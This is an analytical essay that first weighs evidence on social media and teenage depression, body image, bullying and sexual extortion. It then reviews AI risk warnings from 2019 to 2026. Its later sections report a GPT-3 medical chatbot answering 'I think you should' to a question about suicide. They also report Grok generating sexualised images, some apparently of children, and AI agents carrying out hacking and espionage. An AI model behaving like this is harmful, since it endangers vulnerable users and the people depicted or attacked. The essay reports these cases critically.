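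*'Facebook depression' claim is research-challenged* (Collier, 2011) reported that Davila, in a then unpublished study, had found no link between how often young people used social networks and their depressive symptoms. Gwenn O'Keeffe, the paediatrician who was the report's lead author, soon narrowed its claim. She told an interviewer that Facebook was perhaps making things worse for teenagers who were already struggling, but that a normal teenager was "not going to suddenly have a clinical depression because of spending time on Facebook". She had also stressed children with poor self-esteem when she spoke to the Associated Press for Tanner's *Docs warn about Facebook use and teen depression* (2011). This narrower claim was more plausible than the one in the report, but few parents would have heard it.

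Two child psychiatrists at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, Eugene Beresin and Tristan Gorrindo, objected to the term "Facebook depression". In a statement reproduced in WBUR's *Facebook Depression?*, they pointed out that nobody had studied the supposed condition or set criteria for diagnosing it. A student who practises the piano for five hours a day and then becomes depressed, they wrote, does not have "piano depression". Beresin also thought Facebook might help some painfully shy children make friends. Larry Magid, a technology journalist who checked the academy's references, called Facebook depression "a made-up condition" in HuffPost.

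The critics were right about the diagnosis. But Beresin and Gorrindo also said they did not believe Facebook could cause depression, and they had no better evidence for that than the academy had for its claim. Paediatricians wrote the 2011 warning, but they did not base it on what they had seen in their patients, and for the claim about depression they relied mostly on news stories.

### Body image and design for attention

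Specialists in eating disorders gave a more specific warning. In 2012 the Center for Eating Disorders at Sheppard Pratt, a psychiatric hospital in Maryland, published a survey of 600 Facebook users aged 16 to 40. About half said that seeing photos of themselves on the site made them more self-conscious about their bodies. The center's director, Harry Brandt, warned that Facebook was making it easier for people to criticise their own bodies and wish they looked like someone else. Brandt explained how the harm would happen. The academy had barely attempted this, and its report did not mention body image.

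In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said the company's founders had asked themselves, "How do we consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible?" He said likes and comments gave people "a little dopamine hit" that led them to post more, which brought more likes. The founders, he said, had knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) quotes these remarks from a lawsuit against Meta.

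Parker's account is good evidence of what the founders intended, but it contains no data on what happened to users. He also gave it long after the events he described. Facebook introduced its like button in 2009, several years after he stepped down as president, so his description of that feature cannot come from his time in charge.

### Two different questions

Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch, both at New York University, have made the fullest case that social media harms teenagers. They separate two questions that people often confuse: whether ordinary use is safe for a teenager today, and whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed in many Western countries. Social media could be dangerous for teenagers even if that rise had other causes. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that an expert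 report did not support the conclusion that social media had changed teenagers' mental health at the population level. He was addressing only the second question, and the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals.

Haidt and Rausch say they are "making the case for the prosecution". They ask readers to decide what is probably true, as a civil jury would, because making children wait until 16 to use social media would do little harm compared with years of illness. That is a reasonable argument about when governments should act, but it does not make the evidence stronger.

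### Are heavy users more depressed?

Haidt and Rausch's most striking survey result comes from 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. Among girls the ratio was 2.65. The ratio was 2.45 for sleeping less than seven hours a night and 1.22 for poverty. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys used social media for at least five hours a day. In a separate analysis of many studies, each extra hour a day went with 13 percent higher odds of depression. If that holds at every level of use, five hours a day, roughly the American average, would go with 84 percent higher odds than no use (1.13⁵ ≈ 1.84).

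In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated from three large surveys that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in wellbeing between teenagers. They judged this too small to justify a change in policy.

The two sides are partly describing similar numbers in different ways. In an invented example, 20 of 100 heavy users are depressed, compared with 10 of 100 light users. The heavy users have twice the risk, but the correlation between heavy use and depression is only 0.14. Squaring that gives the share of the differences in depression that heavy use explains, about 2 percent. Both figures are correct. The doubled risk would matter to a parent, but four out of five heavy users in this example are not depressed, and most of the differences between teenagers have other causes.

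They also disagree about what to measure. Haidt and Rausch object that critics "blend" depression with unrelated things. One of the surveys that Orben and Przybylski used included questions about whether a child was restless or shared toys. Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the data, counting only social media use and emotional symptoms, and found a link of about 0.20 for girls and 0.04 for boys. Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and also found that social media use was more strongly correlated with depression (0.13) and anxiety (0.18) than with overall wellbeing (0.01).

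Replication Index's *World Happiness, Anglo Youth Decline, & Social Media* objects that researchers who keep narrowing the group and the outcome can usually find a larger effect somewhere. Its author, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, generated most of the text with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but the argument is sound. Its force depends mainly on whether researchers chose the narrower measure before seeing the results. Haidt and Rausch have a good reason to focus on depression, because the 2011 warning named it and a question about sharing toys doesn't measure it. They have a weaker case for looking only at girls, because the paediatricians had warned about both sexes.

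None of these surveys shows whether the use or the depression came first. Candice Odgers, a psychologist and the best-known critic of Haidt's work, argued in Nature in 2024 that young people who already have problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. Replication Index adds that an anxious temperament could cause both heavy use and depression.

Haidt and Rausch answer with studies that followed the same teenagers over time. In one, heavy use among 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 predicted later emotional symptoms. In the study with four yearly measurements, generally heavier users were not generally more depressed, but a rise in a child's own use predicted a later rise in depressive symptoms. Haidt and Rausch also argue that the three studies Odgers cited don't support her, partly because one measured email and direct messages instead of time on social media. But they accept that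 another of the three found that depressed girls later used social media more, and they mention a new study by Cheng and colleagues in which use did not predict later symptoms in either sex. The influence most likely runs in both directions, at different strengths in different children.

Researchers have done little to test the claim O'Keeffe retreated to, that Facebook makes struggling teenagers worse. National Elf Service's *Critical lack of evidence about social media use and youth mental health* describes a review of 143 studies, with nearly 1.1 million adolescents, that found a small link between social media use and symptoms of depression and anxiety. Two-thirds of the studies measured use and symptoms at a single point in time, and only 11 percent of the results came from young people in clinical samples.

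### What happens when people cut down

Haidt and Rausch draw most of their experimental evidence from *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), in which Burnell, Meter and colleagues combined 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants. Some participants gave up or limited social media for a set period, and others carried on as usual. With some problematic results excluded, cutting down reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28 (measured as Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples). The anxiety result means that the average person who cut down was less anxious than about 61 percent of the comparison group. With every study included, the figures were 0.22 for depression and 0.17 for anxiety.

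Other results support the same conclusion. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined 10 trials and estimated an effect on depression of 0.25 (plausible range 0.10 to 0.41). One trial that Haidt and Rausch consider especially important recruited 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25. Those who limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious than those who did not, and slept better.

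Burnell and colleagues were more cautious about their own results. They put the overall effect on wellbeing at 0.17 and concluded that the trials gave "only weak support" for restricting social media. The participants in the 32 trials were all college students or other adults, with an average age of 23, so the trials did not include the schoolchildren whom the 2011 report was about. In 2026, Britain tested restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds: a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the removal of all social media apps. But *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes a small study of the teenagers' experiences that was not designed to measure the restrictions' effects.

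The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 experiments and calculated an average effect of 0.088, with a plausible range from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the range included zero, he concluded that the experiments undermined claims that cutting down on social media would improve teenagers' mental health. But a range that includes zero doesn't show that the effect is zero. Burnell's overall estimate was 0.17, with a range from 0.08 to 0.27, so each estimate falls within the other analysis's range. The two analyses are compatible with the same small benefit, although people cite them as opposites.

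Ferguson's critics think he combined studies that do not belong together. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* calls his design invalid and some of his data wrong. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions*, a 2025 reanalysis of his data, separated the trials by length. According to Haidt and Rausch, breaks of less than a week made people feel slightly worse (−0.175) and longer breaks made them feel slightly better (0.156). The reanalysis suggests that about three weeks may be ideal. Haidt and Rausch think very short breaks cause something like withdrawal. This is plausible, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference by length in their larger collection of studies. *Does Social Media Use Increase Depressive Symptoms?* describes an earlier trial in which up to four weeks without social media made no difference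 to students' loneliness or wellbeing.

A more serious problem is that participants know they are cutting down, and many have heard that social media is bad for them. If expectation alone improved their answers by 0.1 standard deviations, it would account for about half of the measured benefit for depression. Expectation probably doesn't explain all of the benefit, because people who took very short breaks presumably expected to feel better too. But leaving Facebook or Instagram helped at most about a third as much in the two much larger trials before the 2020 American election.

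Haidt and Rausch give three reasons why such trials may instead underestimate the harm. The trials last weeks, while teenagers use social media for years. Participants are mostly past puberty, and Orben's own research suggests that the link between social media use and poor wellbeing is strongest in girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Participants also quit while their friends stay online. In one study, students asked for an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but would have paid to leave if most of their campus left too. These are good reasons to think the true effect on teenagers could be larger, but they don't prove it.

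### From a small effect to a third of all depression

Haidt and Rausch estimate that if young adults cut down for just two weeks, clinical depression among them could fall by about a third. The figure looks far too large for an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, but the arithmetic is easy to check. They use a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. An improvement of 0.22 standard deviations is about 1.5 points. If everyone gains that much:

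share below 41 with an average of 51 ≈ 7.7 percent

share below 41 with an average of 52.5 ≈ 5.0 percent

The share falls by 2.7 percentage points, which is about a third of 7.7. A small shift in the average can therefore move many people across a threshold, so Haidt and Rausch are right that "small" effects can matter in a large population.

But the calculation is right only if everyone gains the same amount, including the most depressed, and none of the effect comes from expectation. If the true gain were 0.05 standard deviations, close to the result of the large election trials, the share would fall only from 7.7 to about 7.0 percent. The larger estimate also comes from adults, so it can't be used to forecast the effect on 14-year-olds.

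### Meta's deactivation test

In 2020 Meta ran its own trial, called Project Mercury, with Nielsen, a media measurement company. A randomly chosen group of people deactivated their Facebook accounts for a week. According to Meta's summary, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. School districts that are suing Meta obtained the documents, which became public in 2025. One researcher had written that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee warned that hiding such results would resemble the conduct of tobacco companies.

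Meta stopped the work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Critics of the published trials similarly object that people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better. The objection is fair, but it was a reason to design a better test. Because Meta controls the product, it could have changed one feature for a random group of users without drawing attention to it, which outside researchers generally cannot do. The result adds only a little to the published trials, because the break lasted a week and the public summary omits the size of the effect. It matters more as evidence that Meta had a relevant finding and did not follow it up.

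Haidt and Rausch also quote many worried employees. One Meta researcher called Instagram "a drug", and a TikTok executive worried that the app was taking time from sleep and eating. Most clinicians Meta surveyed thought social media made their patients' anxiety and depression worse. Employees can reliably describe what a feature is meant to do, but their opinion that it causes illness needs the same testing as anyone else's.

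### Did social media cause the rise after 2010?

The best evidence that social media contributed to the rise comes from natural experiments, such as the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Haidt and Rausch add studies of fast internet connections, which reached some places earlier than others. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, most of all among young people, especially girls and women. A 2026 study of American teenagers from 2009 to 2019 linked broadband to suicidal behaviour. Haidt and Rausch found only one study with the opposite result. It covered the United States from 2000 to 2008 and attributed the improvement in mental health to more jobs and less poverty.

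The weakness of these studies is that fast internet also brought games, pornography, streaming and online shopping. The college study did isolate the effect of a social network, but only in its earliest form.

The formula that tested the brain tumour warning gives a rough idea of how large the contribution could be. If a quarter of girls became heavy users and heavy use really multiplied their risk by 2.65:

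expected rise in depression among girls = 0.25 × (2.65 − 1) ≈ 41 percent

If only a quarter of that extra risk is due to social media, and the rest to temperament and other causes, the rise would be about 10 percent. This estimate excludes any effect on lighter users or on girls whose friends have stopped meeting in person. Social media could therefore have been a major or minor cause of the rise, depending on how much of the link between heavy use and depression is causal.

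International comparisons make it harder to blame social media alone for young people's declining wellbeing. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, compared how people in 136 countries rated their lives in 2006 to 2010 and in 2023 to 2025. Young people's ratings fell, both absolutely and relative to adults', only in Western Europe and in the group of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In regions with about 90 percent of the world's population, young people became happier, or at least gained relative to people over 25. Yet young people use social media in similar ways everywhere, and Latin America combines heavy use with high youth wellbeing. Young people are struggling in both the United States and Britain, but heavier American use explains only a small part of the difference between the two countries, according to Happier Lives Institute's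 *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026).

Haidt and Rausch point to other international data. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories, and between 2012 and 2018 loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries. These surveys covered younger people, used different questions and spanned a shorter period, so both sets of results can be right. But a decline in many countries at once shows that something changed for teenagers in all of them, not what changed.

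Social media may also do more harm in some places than in others. In Western Europe, 15-year-old girls who used it for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower, out of ten, than those who used it for less than an hour. The gap was about half as large for girls elsewhere. For boys, it was about half a point in Western Europe and almost nothing elsewhere. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy use "provides an important part of the explanation" for the decline in some countries. Yet they also state in their summary of the international data that these differences do not account for the large drops. For girls in Britain and Ireland, a sense of belonging at school made about four times as much difference as social media use did.

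Haidt and Rausch's second question is therefore still unanswered. Social media probably contributed to the rise in some countries, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Why expert reports disagree

A search for reviews of technology and young people's mental health published since 2020 returned 3,403 results (Mansfield, 2025). With so much to choose from, committees can easily reach different conclusions. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026), Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three prominent American reports and found that they shared less than 1 percent of their sources. According to Replication Index, the reports came from the US Surgeon General, the American Psychological Association and the National Academies, and only four of 617 papers appeared in all three. Of 355 papers directly about the topic,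 only 59 used designs that could support a claim about cause.

Three honest committees choosing from thousands of papers might pick mostly different ones, so an overlap of under 1 percent does not necessarily mean that each committee picked the studies that suited it. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that the committees had relied on broadly similar kinds of research. The committees differed more in how accurately they cited it, how fully they admitted its limits and how strongly they worded their conclusions. The academy's 2011 paragraph on Facebook depression was also faulty in these three respects.

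### The Los Angeles verdict and the later settlements

The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 awarded K.G.M. $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, the Associated Press reported. Because American law protects companies from responsibility for what other people post, her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds rather than the posts she had seen. The verdict does not settle whether harmful posts would have affected her without those features.

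YouTube appealed on 13 July, six days after Meta. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) notes that YouTube had argued at the trial that it is not a social media platform. Both companies had questioned whether the evidence extended to posts that the law protects. An appeal court could overturn the verdict on such legal grounds without deciding anything about depression.

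A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. The jury set a penalty of $375 million. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every American state and territory over harm to teenagers, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for them. The next Los Angeles trial began in late October with two teenage plaintiffs. Meta settled with both, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

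### Australia's age limit

In December 2025 Australia raised the minimum age for an account on ten platforms from 13 to 16. If enforced, the rule would create a large group of young teenagers who stop using social media at the same time as their friends, which the trials lack, but so far platforms have not enforced it. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the first figures from the country's online safety regulator. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, while the share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent.

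An independent study followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 from before the country's social media ban for under-16s to three months after it. More than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15 and 19 percent of the adolescents had used a fake account. Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. The regulator also checked whether children had moved to chatbots and found no significant change in chatbot use (Holt, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, 2026).

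These figures show that the rule has been hard to enforce, but they don't test whether social media harms teenagers. The share of under-16s using social media fell by 4.4 percentage points. Even if everyone who stopped gained 0.22 standard deviations in wellbeing, the average for all under-16s would rise by about 0.01 standard deviations (0.044 × 0.22), too little for an ordinary survey to detect. A later study could therefore find no improvement in mental health because most children never stopped. The regulator is investigating five platforms, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars.

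Any benefit might also take years to appear. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access. If so, researchers should look for a benefit among children who were too young for an account when the rule began.

### Depression

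The academy's warning was partly right. No distinct condition called Facebook depression exists, and the academy cited poor sources for it in 2011. But the college study shows that a social network can worsen young people's mental health, and most of the trials suggest that cutting down helps a little. The size of the effect in teenagers is still uncertain. Because the academy reached its conclusion without good grounds, its partial success is little evidence that its method was reliable.

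### Body image

Meta's own surveys give the best direct evidence on body image. In one survey across six countries, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image problems worse, while 22 percent said it made them better. In another survey, of 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries, 37 percent of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 percent of all users.

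People are often wrong about the causes of their own problems. Haidt and Rausch reply that social media is more like a food allergy than cancer, because some of its effects appear within minutes and users have many chances to notice them. Their argument is convincing for the discomfort a girl feels while looking at a picture, but less so for depression, which usually develops over weeks or months and has many possible causes.

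Other evidence also suggests that comparison does harm. Comparison with other students was the best explanation for Facebook's effect at American colleges, and people in Meta's trial compared themselves with others less after a week away. In the 2026 study of American teenagers, broadband's effect on girls was associated with dissatisfaction with their bodies.

The eating-disorder specialists' warning has proved partly right. Social media has made many people feel worse about their bodies, as they predicted, but it is still unclear whether it has caused more eating disorders, which are serious illnesses and much rarer than body dissatisfaction. The specialists identified both the harm and how it would happen years before Meta's surveys became public in 2021.

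### Bullying

O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson called cyberbullying the most common online risk for teenagers and warned that it could lead to depression, isolation and suicide. They had better evidence for this than for Facebook depression, including a journal paper on bullying and suicide. In a later Meta survey, 10.8 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said someone had bullied them on the platform in the past week. Among the British 14-year-olds, victims of online harassment were about two and a half times as likely to be depressed as those not involved in it.

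Some of these children would have suffered bullying at school anyway. The academy described cyberbullying as an online form of something that already happened offline. Social media probably added some harm rather than only replacing playground bullying, because a bully can now reach a child at home and in front of a larger audience. A consultant for Snap found in 2022 that disappearing messages could embolden bullies, since they leave less evidence. The American broadband study also linked the effect on girls with cyberbullying.

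This warning proved right in that online bullying is common and good evidence links it to distress. Nobody has measured how much it increased bullying overall. NSRF's *Social media use and age limits for children and adolescents* (2026), a brief on suicide prevention, cites growing evidence linking harmful social media use to suicidal behaviour, but these links, like the one between online bullying and distress, are associations.

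### Sexual extortion

The 2011 report did not mention sexual extortion, in which someone obtains a sexual image of a victim and threatens to share it unless the victim sends money or more images. Its section on "sexting" covered teenagers who sent each other nude photos, and listed distress, suspension from school and prosecution as consequences. The academy thought the main dangers to young people online came from one another and from their own carelessness about privacy, a view that left out organised adult criminals who pretend to be teenagers.

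By 2022 Snap was receiving about 10,000 user reports of sexual extortion every month, and an employee wrote that this was probably a small fraction of the cases. That December the FBI announced that American police had received more than 7,000 reports involving children in the past year, with at least 3,000 victims, most of them boys, and more than a dozen suicides. Snapchat's features for finding new friends make it easy for strangers to contact teenagers.

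The total number of victims is much less certain. Haidt and Rausch suggest it could be well over a million a year across all platforms, but Snap's 10,000 monthly reports were not limited to teenagers, and nobody knows what share of victims report the crime. Their estimate for unwanted sexual advances has similar problems. Meta found that 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received one in the past week. Haidt and Rausch apply that rate to the 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who use any social media and get 5.7 million victims a week, but 13 percent of 39 million is 5.1 million. The rate may also not apply to the wider group, since 19-year-olds on YouTube may have very different experiences from 14-year-olds on Instagram.

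Of the four harms, sexual extortion comes closest to one that early warnings missed. Paediatricians missed it in 2011. The US Justice Department called it a growing threat to children in 2016, but prosecutors already had cases by then, so the department was reporting an existing harm more than giving an early warning. It is much easier to establish that sexual extortion causes harm than to count its victims. Investigators can often read the threats and see when the victim received them, so they don't need a controlled trial to show that the crime did harm.

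## 2019 to 2026: what technologists predicted about text and image generators

Hundreds of millions of people already used Facebook when paediatricians warned about it in 2011. In 2019, by contrast, AI researchers began to publish warnings about products they had not yet released. These were language models, which learn from a large body of text to predict the next word and can therefore continue any text a user starts. Later models generated pictures. Three of the predicted harms can now be checked against events: mass political deception, fake sexual images and help for cyberattackers.

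### Why OpenAI held back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release it, citing "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four such uses that the company could "imagine": writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages.

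OpenAI knew that GPT-2 could write such text, though unreliably. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable, but it did badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI also knew that people wanted to deceive others online, because political groups were already using fake accounts and teams of trolls. But nobody had yet used GPT-2 to do harm, so OpenAI based its warning on what the model could do in principle.

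OpenAI released a much smaller version of the model. It expected that other researchers could rebuild the full one, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions and checking for misuse after each. It also shared the largest versions with outside partners, an early form of the expert testing it later arranged for GPT-4. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) counts four sizes released over nine months. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

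Some researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. The lack of apparent misuse during those nine months does not settle whether they were right, because the fear may have been excessive, the delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

Staged release also works only if the model stays under the company's control. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service. Twelve days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, someone leaked the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

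### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned more about ordinary use than about criminals. They argued that text collected from the whole internet overrepresents dominant views, so a model trained on it absorbs biases that can harm marginalised people. Companies were also collecting more text than anyone could document, which made such problems hard to trace. Bender and her colleagues asked researchers to weigh the environmental and financial costs first and to choose their data carefully instead of "ingesting everything on the web".

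"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that language models are "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves. Weizenbaum had said much the same of ELIZA. Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute whether this describes modern models, but the paper's warnings about bias and cost don't depend on the answer.

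These warnings drew mostly on problems researchers had already found in existing systems. In 2017, for example, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The paper therefore partly reported harm that had already begun and partly predicted that larger models would spread it.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", led Google's team on the ethics of AI. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru after she refused to take her name off the paper, though Google said she had resigned. Judged by its evidence, the paper was a technologists' warning, because it reviewed published research and contained no secret company data. Many people remember it as an insider's disclosure because of the dispute over Gebru's departure.

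### DeepMind's list of 21 risks

Later in 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published the fullest set of predictions. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks and marked each one "observed" or "anticipated", so readers could tell which warnings were based on actual cases and which on reasoning.

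False information and bad medical advice were classed as "observed" risks. In a 2020 test, doctors had asked a medical chatbot built on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it replied "I think you should". All four malicious uses were classed as "anticipated": disinformation, fraud, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and surveillance.

Weidinger and colleagues classed two risks from users treating a chatbot as a person as "anticipated". The first was that people would overestimate a human-like chatbot's abilities and rely on it where that was unsafe, for example for psychotherapy. In their invented example, an anxious user asks for help and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist. The second was that trusting users would reveal private thoughts, which companies could exploit to manipulate them or to build addictive products. Weidinger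 and colleagues noted that users don't have to believe the chatbot is human for them to treat it as a person. In a 2012 experiment, people responded socially to human-like chatbots they knew were machines.

Both entries sensibly extended the findings of small studies of simpler programs, and Weidinger and colleagues admitted that research on powerful chatbots was sparse. The main psychological harm they named was disappointment. They did not mention delusions. Their closest reference to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, was a remark about chatbots that go along with a user's stereotypes.

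The list also had stated limits. It was finished in the summer of 2021, and it excluded both risks that depended on abilities several years away and models that combine language with images.

### Political deception and the 2024 elections

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate he was worried about models that could persuade people through one-to-one conversation, with an election due the next year. In January 2024, when dozens of countries were about to vote, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts.

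Some people did try to deceive voters with AI. In January 2024, thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 16 viral AI fakes or falsehoods connected with Britain's election and 11 with the European and French elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its apps during major elections, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure.

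Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). A deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording made with AI. They found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. If so, the forecasts were wrong to assume that the difficulty of making fakes limited political lying, because liars already had plenty of material and struggled mainly to get people to believe it.

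These counts are good evidence about fakes that many people saw, but much weaker evidence about text. Weidinger and colleagues thought the biggest danger was false "majority opinions", in which a program writes thousands of comments that seem to come from different people. Their example, which predated modern language models, was the flood of automated submissions to an American consultation on internet rules in 2017. A count of viral deepfakes would miss a campaign like that, because each comment is unremarkable and nobody can reliably tell who wrote it.

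Newer experiments have made Altman's worry more plausible. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger shift than political advertisements usually produce. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about 10 points. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do so.

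The prediction that deepfakes would deceive voters on a large scale in 2024 did not come true. It is still unclear whether chatbots or floods of fake comments can sway an election.

### Fake sexual images

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces added. Deeptrace, a company that built software to detect fakes, found 14,678 deepfake videos for its report *The State of Deepfakes* (2019). Of these, 96 percent were pornographic, though much of the public discussion of deepfakes was about politicians. The people in the pornographic videos were all women, mostly actresses and musicians.

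The 96 percent figure is imprecise because pornographic sites that specialise in deepfakes are easier to search than private messages. But the researchers already had thousands of cases, so they only had to predict that this harm would grow as the tools became cheaper.

Fake nudes did become more common, and the victims included people who were not famous. Early methods needed many pictures of the victim, but later apps needed only one. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child protection charity, about one in 17 said someone had made a fake nude of them. Around the start of 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its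 definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so the number of fake nudes was lower.

The warning about fake nudes proved right, but the two best-known lists of risks from language models barely touched on it. Weidinger and colleagues had excluded image generators, and OpenAI mentioned deepfakes in 2019 mainly as a reason for the public to be more sceptical of what it sees. Scepticism protects viewers from a false political video, but it does little for a girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. She needs someone to stop the software from making the picture, or to take it down. In May 2025 the United States passed a law requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

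### Help for cyberattackers

Weidinger and colleagues warned tentatively about cyberattacks. In 2021 a person still had to correct the code that language models wrote, but the researchers thought later tools might need less help to produce simple working programs, including malware (software designed to do damage or steal data). They did not say when this might happen or how capable a model would have to be.

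For several years the evidence that AI helped hackers was weak. In February 2024 Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* reported that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had yet seen particularly novel attacks that used AI. OpenAI said its models gave hackers "limited, incremental" help. In November 2025 Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* called the results unimpressive. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found only 12 of the AI-related malware samples in its collection, or 3 percent, on machines the company protects.

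There were signs of change, too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to find weaknesses and steal passwords. Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking* describes this as the first publicly documented espionage campaign run largely by autonomous AI. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported on a ransomware attack, in which criminals demand money to restore a victim's data. The AI agent used in the attack took 31 seconds to rewrite its attack code and seems to have invented the bitcoin address for the payment.

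On 3 November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the rise had begun about two months before the public heard of it.

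Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model carry out an attack step by step. Security teams had built such software to test their own defences. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, it had found and exploited a weakness in the way a database handled requests.

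### Why the warning looked false for years

Suppose that in 2021 someone thought there was an even chance that the warning about cyberattacks was true. Suppose also that, if it was true, the attacks had a 20 percent chance of starting in any given year. (Both figures are invented.) After five quiet years, the calculation would be:

chance that the warning is true = (0.5 × 0.8⁵) / (0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 25 percent

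That calculation justifies growing more sceptical each year only if the attacks could have started at any time. If they had to wait for tools that did not yet exist, those five years would have been quiet whether or not the warning was true, and the chance should have stayed at 50 percent. The warning gave neither a date nor a level of capability, so nobody could tell which calculation was right.

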